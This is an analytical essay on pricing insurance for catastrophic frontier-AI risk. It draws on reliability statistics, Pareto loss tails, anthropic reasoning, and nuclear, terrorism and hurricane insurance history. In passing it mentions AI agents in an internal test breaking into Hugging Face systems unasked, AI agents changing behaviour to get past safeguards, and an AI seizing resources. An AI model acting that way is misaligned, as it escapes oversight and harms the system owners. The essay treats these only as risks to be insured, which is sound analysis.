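Littlewood and Strigini reached the same limit with Bayesian methods. For an observer who starts with a certain kind of ignorance, a system that has run for some time without failing has a 50% chance of running for that long again, so four years without a failure would give even odds of another four. In another of their examples, to conclude after 1,000 hours of successful testing that a system had an even chance of lasting a million hours, an observer had to believe before the tests that the chance was already 46%.

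The software may still be safe. American telephone switches, which contained complex software, reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year. But their makers could show this only after many copies had been in use for a long time.

Littlewood and Strigini concluded in a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), that their basic message still held. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, so the main doubts were now about whether the simulation was realistic and whether the software that checked the answers was correct. They also said they had never set a fixed numerical limit, though others had attributed one to them. AI developers can likewise run millions of simulated tasks, and an insurer should have the same doubts about the results.

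Insurers can avoid depending on a very low failure rate. British nuclear guidance in the early 1990s didn't let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so plants that needed more protection had to add a separate safety system. An insurer could similarly refuse to assume a lower failure rate for any AI model than the evidence supports, and require a separate control wherever a failure could be catastrophic.

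### How many trials there have been

The 14% bound depends on treating 20 developer-years as 20 separate trials. If developers use such similar methods that they would all share the same fault, their five records are closer to a single four-year record. Four years without a catastrophe on a single record give a bound of 53% for each developer.

The calculation also assumes that the risk stayed the same while developers replaced their models several times. According to Carpenter and colleagues, the announcement of Claude Mythos in April 2026 led the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve to call in leading banks to discuss the threat. If a catastrophic cyberattack requires hacking ability similar to that of Mythos, the years before its announcement provide almost no evidence of how likely such an attack is. Even if all five developers had had such a model since April, those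 eight months would add up to only 3.3 developer-years, and the upper bound would be 59%.

A run of safe models gives an insurer only limited evidence that the next one will be safe. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that has succeeded *n* times out of *n*. An observer who knows nothing else should put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 92% after ten safe models. Even this estimate assumes the new product is like the old ones, and they knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

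A developer could object that its models have answered an enormous number of queries without a catastrophe, and that an insurer should count queries instead of years. The table compares four units of exposure, using invented numbers for releases and queries.

| Unit | Clean record | 95% upper bound | Kind of catastrophe it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry-years | 4 | 53% per year | One with a cause that all developers share |
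| Developer-years | 20 | 14% per year | One that starts inside a single company |
| Model releases | 60 | 4.9% per release | One caused by a flaw in a new model |
| Queries | 1 trillion | 3 in a trillion per query | One that any query could set off |

The bound per query is far tighter, but it is valid only if every query has the same small, independent chance of causing a catastrophe. That may be roughly true when people ask a chatbot for help with a weapon. It was not true of the Hugging Face break-in, because those agents were in an internal test and no customer had asked them for anything. A flaw that matters only when a model controls a power grid could also go unnoticed through a trillion harmless queries.

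Even when queries are the right unit, a tiny upper bound on the risk per query can still allow a large risk per year. The industry in the table handled an average of 250 billion queries a year. At the upper bound of 3 catastrophes per trillion queries, that volume would produce an expected 0.75 catastrophes a year, or a 53% chance of at least one. This matches the figure in the first row because both rows describe the same four years without a catastrophe. If people send a trillion queries next year, the upper bound on the chance of at least one catastrophe that year rises to 95%.

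Counting queries is more useful for dividing the risk among customers. A deployer that handles 10 million queries a year would have an upper bound of 0.003%, or $30,000 a year for $1 billion of cover, if its queries are no more dangerous than anyone else's.

### When the average loss is infinite

So far the calculations have concerned only how often catastrophes happen. Their size may be even harder to learn from past losses. Suppose AI losses of at least $1 million follow a Pareto distribution, a common model for losses in which a few events make up most of the total. The chance that a loss exceeds *x* is then:

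($1 million / x)^α

If the exponent α is 1, one loss in ten exceeds $10 million and one in 100 exceeds $100 million. Losses between $1 million and $10 million add about $2.3 million to the average. Losses between $10 million and $100 million are ten times as large but a tenth as common, so they also add about $2.3 million. Each further tenfold range adds the same amount, without end, so the average is infinite. If α is below 1, each range adds more than the one before. The average is finite only if α is above 1.

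Any real record of losses has a finite average, but in such cases it is a poor guide to future losses. With an α of 1, the largest of 100 losses would typically be about $140 million, and the largest of 1,000 would be about $1.4 billion. The average therefore tends to keep rising as the insurer collects more losses, and before the first catastrophe it will usually be much too low.

Real losses can't be infinite, because there is only so much to destroy. In practice, an infinite average means the expected loss depends heavily on the largest possible loss, which nobody has seen. An insurer can protect itself with a policy limit. With an α of 1, the average payment per loss is $4.9 million under a limit of $50 million and $12.5 million under a limit of $100 billion.

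Nobody knows what α is for AI losses, or whether they follow this distribution. If an insurer estimated an α of 1 from 50 losses, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.72 to 1.28, so the insurer couldn't tell whether the average loss was finite. The chance that a given loss exceeds $1 billion could be from about 1 in 145 to 1 in 6,900. Even that range would be right only if catastrophes are larger versions of ordinary failures, but catastrophes often have different causes, as the Texas City refinery explosion did.

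### Losses that nobody pays

If a catastrophe happens, insurers' files may record only a small part of it. Trout discusses "judgment-proof" firms, which don't have enough assets to pay for all the harm they might be liable for.

Suppose a frontier model causes $100 billion of damage, the figure AIUC has suggested for an AI catastrophe. Its developer has $300 million of liability insurance, about what OpenAI reportedly has, and $20 billion of other assets. The developer's insurers would record a loss of $300 million, or 0.3% of the damage. Victims might recover another $20 billion from the developer. The remaining $80 billion or so would fall on the victims, their own insurers or the government.

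Boiler insurers' files understated the Brockton explosion for the same reason. The victims' own insurers would hold more of the record, but it would be scattered across many companies and lines of business. A developer that can lose no more than it owns also has less reason to prevent the worst outcomes.

### Catastrophes that leave no observers

An event that killed everyone would leave no one to record it. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this makes history look safer than it was. The paper is mainly about natural disasters such as asteroid impacts, but it also lists AI as a possible cause of human extinction.

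In the simplest example from Ćirković and colleagues, there is a 50% chance of a giant volcanic eruption in a certain period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving one. Among 1,000 planets in this position, 500 would have an eruption, and people would survive on 50 of those. People would also survive on the 500 planets without an eruption, so 50 of the 550 planets that still have people, or 9%, would have had one. Survivors who took 9% as the true chance would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The error is larger for deadlier events. For events that would certainly cause extinction, Ćirković and colleagues say we should have no confidence in estimates from history.

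The main objection, made by Thomas (2024) in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, is that survival is itself evidence of a low rate. Suppose people find two eruptions in the past 20 such periods and want to know whether the chance of an eruption in each period is 50% or 9%. If they take their survival for granted, two eruptions are about 18 times as likely under the higher rate, because survivors tend to have been lucky. But surviving all 20 periods is about 28,000 times as likely under the lower rate. Overall, the evidence favours 9% by about 1,600 to 1, so the observed frequency of two in 20 was a good guide.

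Thomas adds that an observer on Mars, in no danger from the eruptions, would draw this conclusion from Earth's history. People on Earth have essentially the same evidence, so they should draw it too, even though they couldn't have seen a fatal eruption in their own past. This seems right, although philosophers still disagree about how to reason from the fact of one's own existence.

The dispute makes little difference to an insurer. If Thomas is right, four years without an extinction are as informative as four years without any other kind of event, which still leaves an upper bound of 53% on the annual probability of extinction. If Ćirković and colleagues are right, those four years are even weaker evidence. Most catastrophes an insurer might have to pay for, including one that cost $100 billion, would leave plenty of people to record them, so the dispute doesn't affect what their absence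 shows.

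## How insurers priced nuclear, terrorism and hurricane risk with few losses

Insurers have covered rare disasters before, sometimes with almost as little loss data as they have for frontier AI. In the 1950s, American nuclear insurers guessed at prices and strictly limited how much they could lose. Until September 2001, insurers usually charged nothing for terrorism risk. Insurers covering hurricanes relied on past losses until Hurricane Andrew, in 1992, left eleven of them insolvent.

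### Nuclear power

A 1954 US law opened nuclear power to private companies, which soon asked insurers for $50 million to $100 million of liability cover. Butler guessed in *Liability Insurance for the Nuclear Energy Hazard*, a 1959 paper for actuaries, that American and foreign insurers together could then supply at most $20 million for any one risk. To offer more, American insurers formed two pools in spring 1956, which by 1959 had 246 members and offered $60 million per site. Members promised not to insure reactors on their own, and from 1958 insurers added nuclear exclusions to nearly all other liability policies, so each member knew the most it could lose in one accident.

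Insurers knew little else about the risk. The government's own reactors had a good safety record. In March 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission reported experts' guesses that a large reactor had between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in a billion chance of a serious accident each year. Some experts thought the risk was too uncertain to put a number on. Estimates of the property damage from an accident ranged from $500,000 to $7 billion.

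Butler described the pricing as largely "flying by the seat of your pants." The pools' committees looked at how insurers priced suspension bridges and ocean liners, but learned nothing conclusive. They also noted that banks charged 0.25% to 0.5% a year for a promise to lend money, which would be $150,000 to $300,000 on $60 million. They then compared each reactor with a hypothetical standard reactor on type, use, power, location and containment (the outer shell meant to hold in radiation).

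Their highest quote by 1959 was $364,000 a year for $60 million of cover. The last column below assumes that 70% of the premium pays for losses and that any loss reaching a layer uses up the whole layer.

| Layer of cover | Yearly price per $1 million | Losses the price would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| First $1 million | $56,000 | One in 26 years |
| Next $4 million | $28,000 | One in 51 years |
| Next $5 million | $11,200 | One in 128 years |
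| Next $10 million | $5,600 | One in 255 years |
| Next $20 million | $2,800 | One in 510 years |
| Last $20 million | $1,400 | One in 1,020 years |

The premium for the last layer was enough to pay for a very large loss about 100 times as often as the commission's most pessimistic figure implied. Butler explains that an underwriter needs some premium for putting large sums at risk, however remote the hazard, so the price doesn't mean the insurers expected that many accidents.

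To protect customers from overcharging, the nuclear insurance pools put about 70% of premiums into a fund for losses and, after ten years, refunded whatever they had not needed. McClure, in *A Review of Nuclear Energy Insurance*, reports that the fund took in almost $12 million from 1957 to 1967 and incurred losses of $112,378. Customers from 1958 got back 99% of the part of their premiums that went into the fund. If the fund had run out, the pools' members would have had to pay the remaining losses. McClure wrote in 1968 that the pools still didn't know whether their premiums were about right.

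Under the Price-Anderson Act of September 1957, the government promised $500 million on top of the pools' $60 million and capped liability at the combined $560 million. That was 8% of the worst property damage estimated in the commission's report, so in such an accident the victims would have borne most of the loss unless Congress voted more money.

According to Butler, the nuclear insurance pools formed more than a year before the Act and accepted their first customer six months before it. Those dates don't fit well with Trout's claim that the government had to strong-arm insurers into offering nuclear cover. But the commission had appointed the group of insurers that proposed the pools, and Congress was already discussing a government guarantee, so insurers had reason to expect help.

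### Inspection and Three Mile Island

The pools also inspected reactors. They budgeted 5% of liability premiums for this, compared with the usual 3.5% for liability insurance and about half of all premiums at the boiler insurers. The property policy let the pools suspend cover immediately if an engineer found a dangerous machine and the owner refused to take it out of service.

American Nuclear Insurers, the pools' successor, still inspects plants and adds surcharges for poor engineering. Trout reports that the insurer's ratings correlate with the regulator's reports and with a safety index that the industry normally keeps private. The insurer can therefore probably tell a well-run plant from a badly run one, but there have been too few serious accidents to check its ratings against them.

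The main test was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. The containment held in most of the radiation. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the pools paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003. The payments were about half the policy limit at the time. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) reports that no American nuclear accident has cost the public more than the first layer of insurance.

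The plant's owner fared much worse, as cleaning up the site cost around $1 billion, more than three times its property insurance. The regulator now requires plant owners to carry at least $1.06 billion of cover for damage at the site. The industry also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes how the institute once told a company's board and the regulator that two senior executives had ignored warnings, which led to the executives' removal. The nuclear operators' mutual insurer requires its members to belong to the institute.

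Plant operators have since taken over the layer that the government used to guarantee. Each site now carries $500 million of insurance, according to American Nuclear Insurers. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country has to contribute. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* puts this second layer at about $13 billion and describes the government as the third. But the Congressional Research Service says that Congress would have to approve any further payment, and that the Act doesn't specify where the money would come from. Victims might also wait a long time for the second layer, because operators together have to pay at most about $2.3 billion a year.

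Trout's best evidence that nuclear insurers priced well is a 1981 study of their premiums. It inferred that they expected serious core damage about once in 400 reactor-years, while a government study had estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 analysis of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate, so they were right not to trust the official one. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the 1981 study came out two years after Three Mile Island and the premiums may already have reflected that accident. Insurers also charge extra when they are uncertain, and a price with a large safety margin will look like a good forecast whenever the official estimate is too low.

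### Terrorism

Before September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. Trout notes that they kept doing so even after attacks that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The September 11 attacks then caused insured losses of $32.5 billion, and insurers and reinsurers quickly excluded terrorism or raised their prices. Chicago's O'Hare airport had been paying $125,000 a year for $750 million of cover. Afterwards it paid $6.9 million for $150 million of cover, more than 275 times as much per dollar insured.

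Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. The act requires insurers to offer commercial customers terrorism cover, and the government shares the largest losses. Under the rules in force since 2020, an insurer pays a deductible equal to 20% of its premiums in the relevant lines, and the government pays 80% of the rest. If an insurer with $500 million of premiums suffered a $1 billion loss, it would pay $280 million and the government $720 million. If total losses are below a certain level, the Treasury must recover some or all of what it pays through surcharges on commercial policies. The programme does not cover losses above $100 billion a year.

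To price terrorism risk, modelling firms combined engineers' calculations of what a bomb of a given size would do to a given building with estimates of the chance of an attack. They consulted former intelligence and counter-terrorism officials for these estimates, because terrorists choose their targets and adapt to defences. Trout reports that underwriters are very unsure of these models but think they are better than nothing.

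Since 2016 the Treasury has also asked insurers each year to estimate their losses from a hypothetical attack. Carpenter and colleagues describe the 2026 scenario, in which terrorists crash a fuel-laden cargo plane into data centres in Virginia and use malware against a cloud provider. In one modelled attack on nuclear plants, losses exceeded $240 billion. The programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

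Carpenter and colleagues want a similar exercise for AI, and point out that terrorism insurance seemed hopeless in late 2001 but now thrives. This is good evidence that a government backstop can bring insurers back. It is weaker evidence about their prices, because the programme paid no claims in its first two decades. The yearly exercise also estimates the cost of a given attack, but not its likelihood. A similar exercise for AI could improve estimates of severity and show which insurers would take losses together, but it would not show how often losses occur.

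### Hurricanes

Unlike nuclear and terrorism insurers, hurricane insurers had a long record of losses, but they underestimated their risk by relying on it. They typically averaged about 30 years of storm losses to set the catastrophe part of a premium. Few severe hurricanes had hit South Florida since the mid-1960s, while many more people had moved to the coast. When Hurricane Andrew struck south of Miami on 24 August 1992, insured losses reached about $15.5 billion and eleven insurers failed. Allstate paid out more than all the profit it had made in Florida in 53 years.

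A few firms had been simulating hurricanes since the late 1980s, but most insurers paid little attention. Within hours of Hurricane Andrew's landfall, one of the simulation firms, Applied Insurance Research, told its clients that losses could exceed $13 billion. Many insurers thought the estimate was absurd until the claims came in.

A hurricane model has four parts, or modules:

1. The event module creates thousands of years of imaginary storms, each with a track, size, speed and central pressure. It draws these from patterns in the historical record and from meteorology.
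2. The hazard module calculates the wind speed at each insured building, allowing for how a storm weakens over land and how hills, trees and other buildings slow the wind.
3. The vulnerability module converts wind speed into damage, as a share of the building's value. It uses engineering tests and past claims, and distinguishes between, say, brick houses and mobile homes.
4. The financial module applies deductibles, policy limits and reinsurance to find out who pays.

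Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 identical coastal houses worth $200,000 each, with a $4,000 deductible. For simplicity, only three kinds of storm can hit them, and each kind does the same damage to every house.

| Storm | Chance per year | Damage per house | Insurer pays | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 6% | $2,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Strong | 1.5% | $16,000 | $120 million | $1.8 million |
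| Extreme | 0.25% | $80,000 | $760 million | $1.9 million |

The expected loss is $3.7 million a year, or $370 per house. An insurer that relied on 30 years of its own claims would have a 59% chance of having seen neither a strong nor an extreme storm, in which case it would conclude that the risk cost nothing. Even if it had seen one strong storm, it would probably not know that it could lose $760 million.

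Scientists can test most of these modules separately. They compare the simulated storms with the roughly 300 hurricanes that have hit the American mainland since 1851, the simulated winds with readings from weather stations, and the simulated damage with claims. In 1995 Florida set up a commission of independent experts to do this. It sends a team to question each modelling firm and examine its work. Insurers in the state can use only models the commission has accepted to justify their rates.

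Insurers can't directly test a hurricane model's estimate of a once-in-400-years loss, and the model can leave things out. When the levees in New Orleans broke during Hurricane Katrina in 2005, early estimates of insured losses were far too low, partly because the models didn't allow for flooding on that scale. Insurers bore the hurricane losses that their policies covered, unless the losses made them insolvent. After Hurricane Andrew in 1992, they passed more of the worst losses to reinsurers and investors, and Florida set up a state fund to reimburse insurers.

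### When sparse data lead to better models

In a December 2025 article, Trout describes in general terms when insurers make this effort. With a new risk that causes small, frequent losses, they can start with low limits, do little modelling and wait for claims to come in. They may underprice to gather data faster. If one loss could ruin them, waiting for claims is too risky, so they either leave the market or study how losses would arise, which he calls causal modelling.

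He concludes that insurance could make frontier AI safer, but only if the law sets up the market properly. A few leading developers should have to buy large amounts of cover for named catastrophes, which would make it worthwhile to inspect each developer in detail. A single specialised insurer, ideally owned by the developers, should provide the cover, because competing insurers have little reason to fund safety research that their rivals can use for free. Developers should also be liable without proof of negligence. Courts tend to judge negligence against normal practice, so a monopoly insurer could otherwise save money by keeping the industry's standards low.

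The three cases support only part of this argument, because a shortage of data did not by itself push insurers into modelling. Nuclear insurers studied the hazard before they sold cover, although their refunds were also a way of waiting to see what losses occurred. Terrorism insurers built models only after a ruinous loss. Hurricane models were available for several years before Hurricane Andrew, but most insurers ignored them.

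Trout explains some of these failures by separating known unknowns, which insurers price fairly well, from dangers they haven't thought of, among which he counts the September 11 attacks. On that view, insurers are better placed to price frontier AI, because people are already discussing its catastrophic risks. But Florida's insurers knew about hurricanes in 1991 and still underestimated how large the losses could be, and an AI insurer could easily make the same mistake.

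### Compulsory insurance

In a 2024 paper, Trout proposed making developers liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause or easily could have caused catastrophic losses. Liability would be strict, so victims would not need to prove fault. Only the developer would be liable, up to a cap, as in the nuclear system. Developers would have to insure against this liability. He argues that they would otherwise take too little care, partly because they can't lose more than they own. The most successful developers may also be those that most underestimate the danger, and a premium would make them pay for some of that risk in advance.

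The 2025 article suggests requiring cover of at least $2 billion per developer and barring developers from using their own captive insurers. Insurers told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars at a yearly price of 6% to 10% of the limit, and that cover much above $500 million would probably be unavailable. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, if insurers were willing to sell that much. He would therefore threaten to make insurers provide the cover jointly if developers failed to form a mutual.

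An annual premium of 6% to 10% of the coverage limit would pay for a total loss every 10 to 17 years, so insurers must be charging much of it because they don't know the risk. Trout concedes that insurers will struggle to tell safer developers from riskier ones. Insurers could still refuse to cover developers that lack certain safeguards, and could charge by the scale of a developer's operations. But charging by scale would discourage wide deployment more than carelessness.

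The Atomic Energy Commission's first rules for reactors required so little insurance that most operators needed only about as much as many motorists carried. Butler writes that the pools might have closed down without their commitments to Congress and their other customers. An AI insurer set up to inspect a handful of developers could face the same problem if the law required only small policies.

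CSIS wants Congress to prepare a Price-Anderson-style federal backstop for AI catastrophes, but to introduce it in stages. Staging makes sense because a guarantee introduced before any safety conditions would protect developers while requiring little of them.

### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers began selling catastrophe bonds a few years after Hurricane Andrew. Investors put money into a separate fund and receive a high yearly payment. If a defined disaster happens, some or all of their money goes towards the damage. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose that AI developers issue such bonds. An independent safety index would set part of the yearly payment, so a safer developer would pay less.

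Reti and Weil assume that investors would lose an average of 2% of the fund each year, and would want that 2% plus another four to six times as much for taking the risk, so the yearly payment would be 10% to 14% of the fund. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would support a fund of roughly $350 million to $500 million. That is at most 0.5% of the $100 billion that AIUC has suggested for an AI catastrophe. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

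The 2% is a guess. Investors in hurricane bonds can check a modelling firm's estimate by comparing its simulated storms with real ones. With AI bonds, the large extra payment would have to make up for the lack of a model. The safety index has the same weakness as the old fire schedules, because nobody knows how much a better score reduces the chance of a catastrophe. Reti runs a start-up that measures AI risk, so he would benefit from a market that needed such scores.

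Developers and investors would also have to agree on what counts as a disaster. Waiting for a court to award damages would be accurate but slow. A measurable trigger, such as an AI gaining control of more than a certain amount of resources, would pay faster but might not match the harm. Payment could also depend on total AI losses across the industry, but then a careful developer's bond might pay out because of a careless developer's failure. Reti and Weil suggest moving the money into escrow after a technical failure and having a court decide on payment later.

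They add that if investors refused to buy at plausible prices, this would suggest that the risk is higher than developers think. But investors could also refuse because they don't understand the risk, or because an AI disaster would probably lower the value of their technology shares at the same time.

### Asking experts

Insurers could also estimate the missing probabilities through expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting judgments. In the mathematician Roger Cooke's method, experts first give ranges for quantities whose true values the organisers know or will soon learn. Experts whose ranges are narrow and usually contain the true value then get more weight when the missing probabilities are estimated. For AI, the test questions could include how many containment failures a developer will record in the next three months.

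How an insurer combines experts' estimates can affect the price as much as which experts it asks. Suppose three experts put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. Their average is 0.37%, which makes $1 billion of cover worth $3.7 million a year. Their geometric mean, which gives less weight to the highest figure, is 0.046%, which makes the same cover worth about $460,000 a year.

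Hurricane insurers have also used expert judgment. In 2005 the modelling firm RMS asked four scientists how active the next five years would be, and their answers raised its estimates of average losses by about 40% along the Gulf coast and in Florida. After that year, no major hurricane hit the American mainland until 2017. Even at the old long-run rate, five years without one had only about a 5% chance, so the lull is modest evidence against the panel. RMS could at least compare its experts' answers with a century of storms, whereas AI experts could do well on every test question about small incidents and still be wrong about catastrophes.

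### Whether the nuclear case answers the main objection

The main objection to copying hurricane models for AI is that they rest on physics and on data from many smaller storms, while AI has no agreed causal model. Unlike a storm, an AI agent may also change its behaviour to get past a safeguard. Even *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), which calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI, accepts that the sources and likelihood of AI catastrophes can seem unclear by comparison.

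Supporters of AI insurance can reply that nuclear insurers also began without such a model. The first full study of the likelihood of reactor accidents came out in 1975. By then the pools had been selling cover for eighteen years, inspecting plants and paying refunds, without serious difficulty.

This reply is right about how insurers can start, but they understood more than it suggests. Nuclear engineers in 1957 couldn't say how often a reactor would fail, but they knew that fuel without cooling would melt and that a strong containment could keep the radiation in. The pools based their five rating factors on that knowledge. AI researchers can't yet give insurers an equally reliable list of what makes a catastrophe more likely, and AI models change much faster than reactors did.

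Nuclear insurers could also tell when an insured event had happened, because instruments detect radiation. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that insurers and their customers may disagree about what counts as an AI incident. For example, if a criminal used an AI model to help plan an attack on a power grid, the insurer and the customer could argue for years over whether the model had caused the damage.

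The pools also never priced the full loss from a catastrophe. Their $60 million of cover was less than 1% of the worst property damage in the government's report. Trout notes that the maximum cover has not grown substantially since then, after adjusting for inflation. The pools stayed solvent because the limit was low and accidents were few, so their solvency doesn't show that they knew the chance of a disaster. Much of what the industry later learned about that chance came from government research, including the regulator's programme for scoring near misses.

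The nuclear case therefore supports a modest AI pool. Even without a reliable probability of loss, insurers could offer each developer a few hundred million dollars of cover, demand the right to inspect and to suspend cover, and return unused premiums after some years. But the pools' experience gives no reason to think the premium would reflect the actual risk, and someone else would have to pay nearly all of a $100 billion loss.
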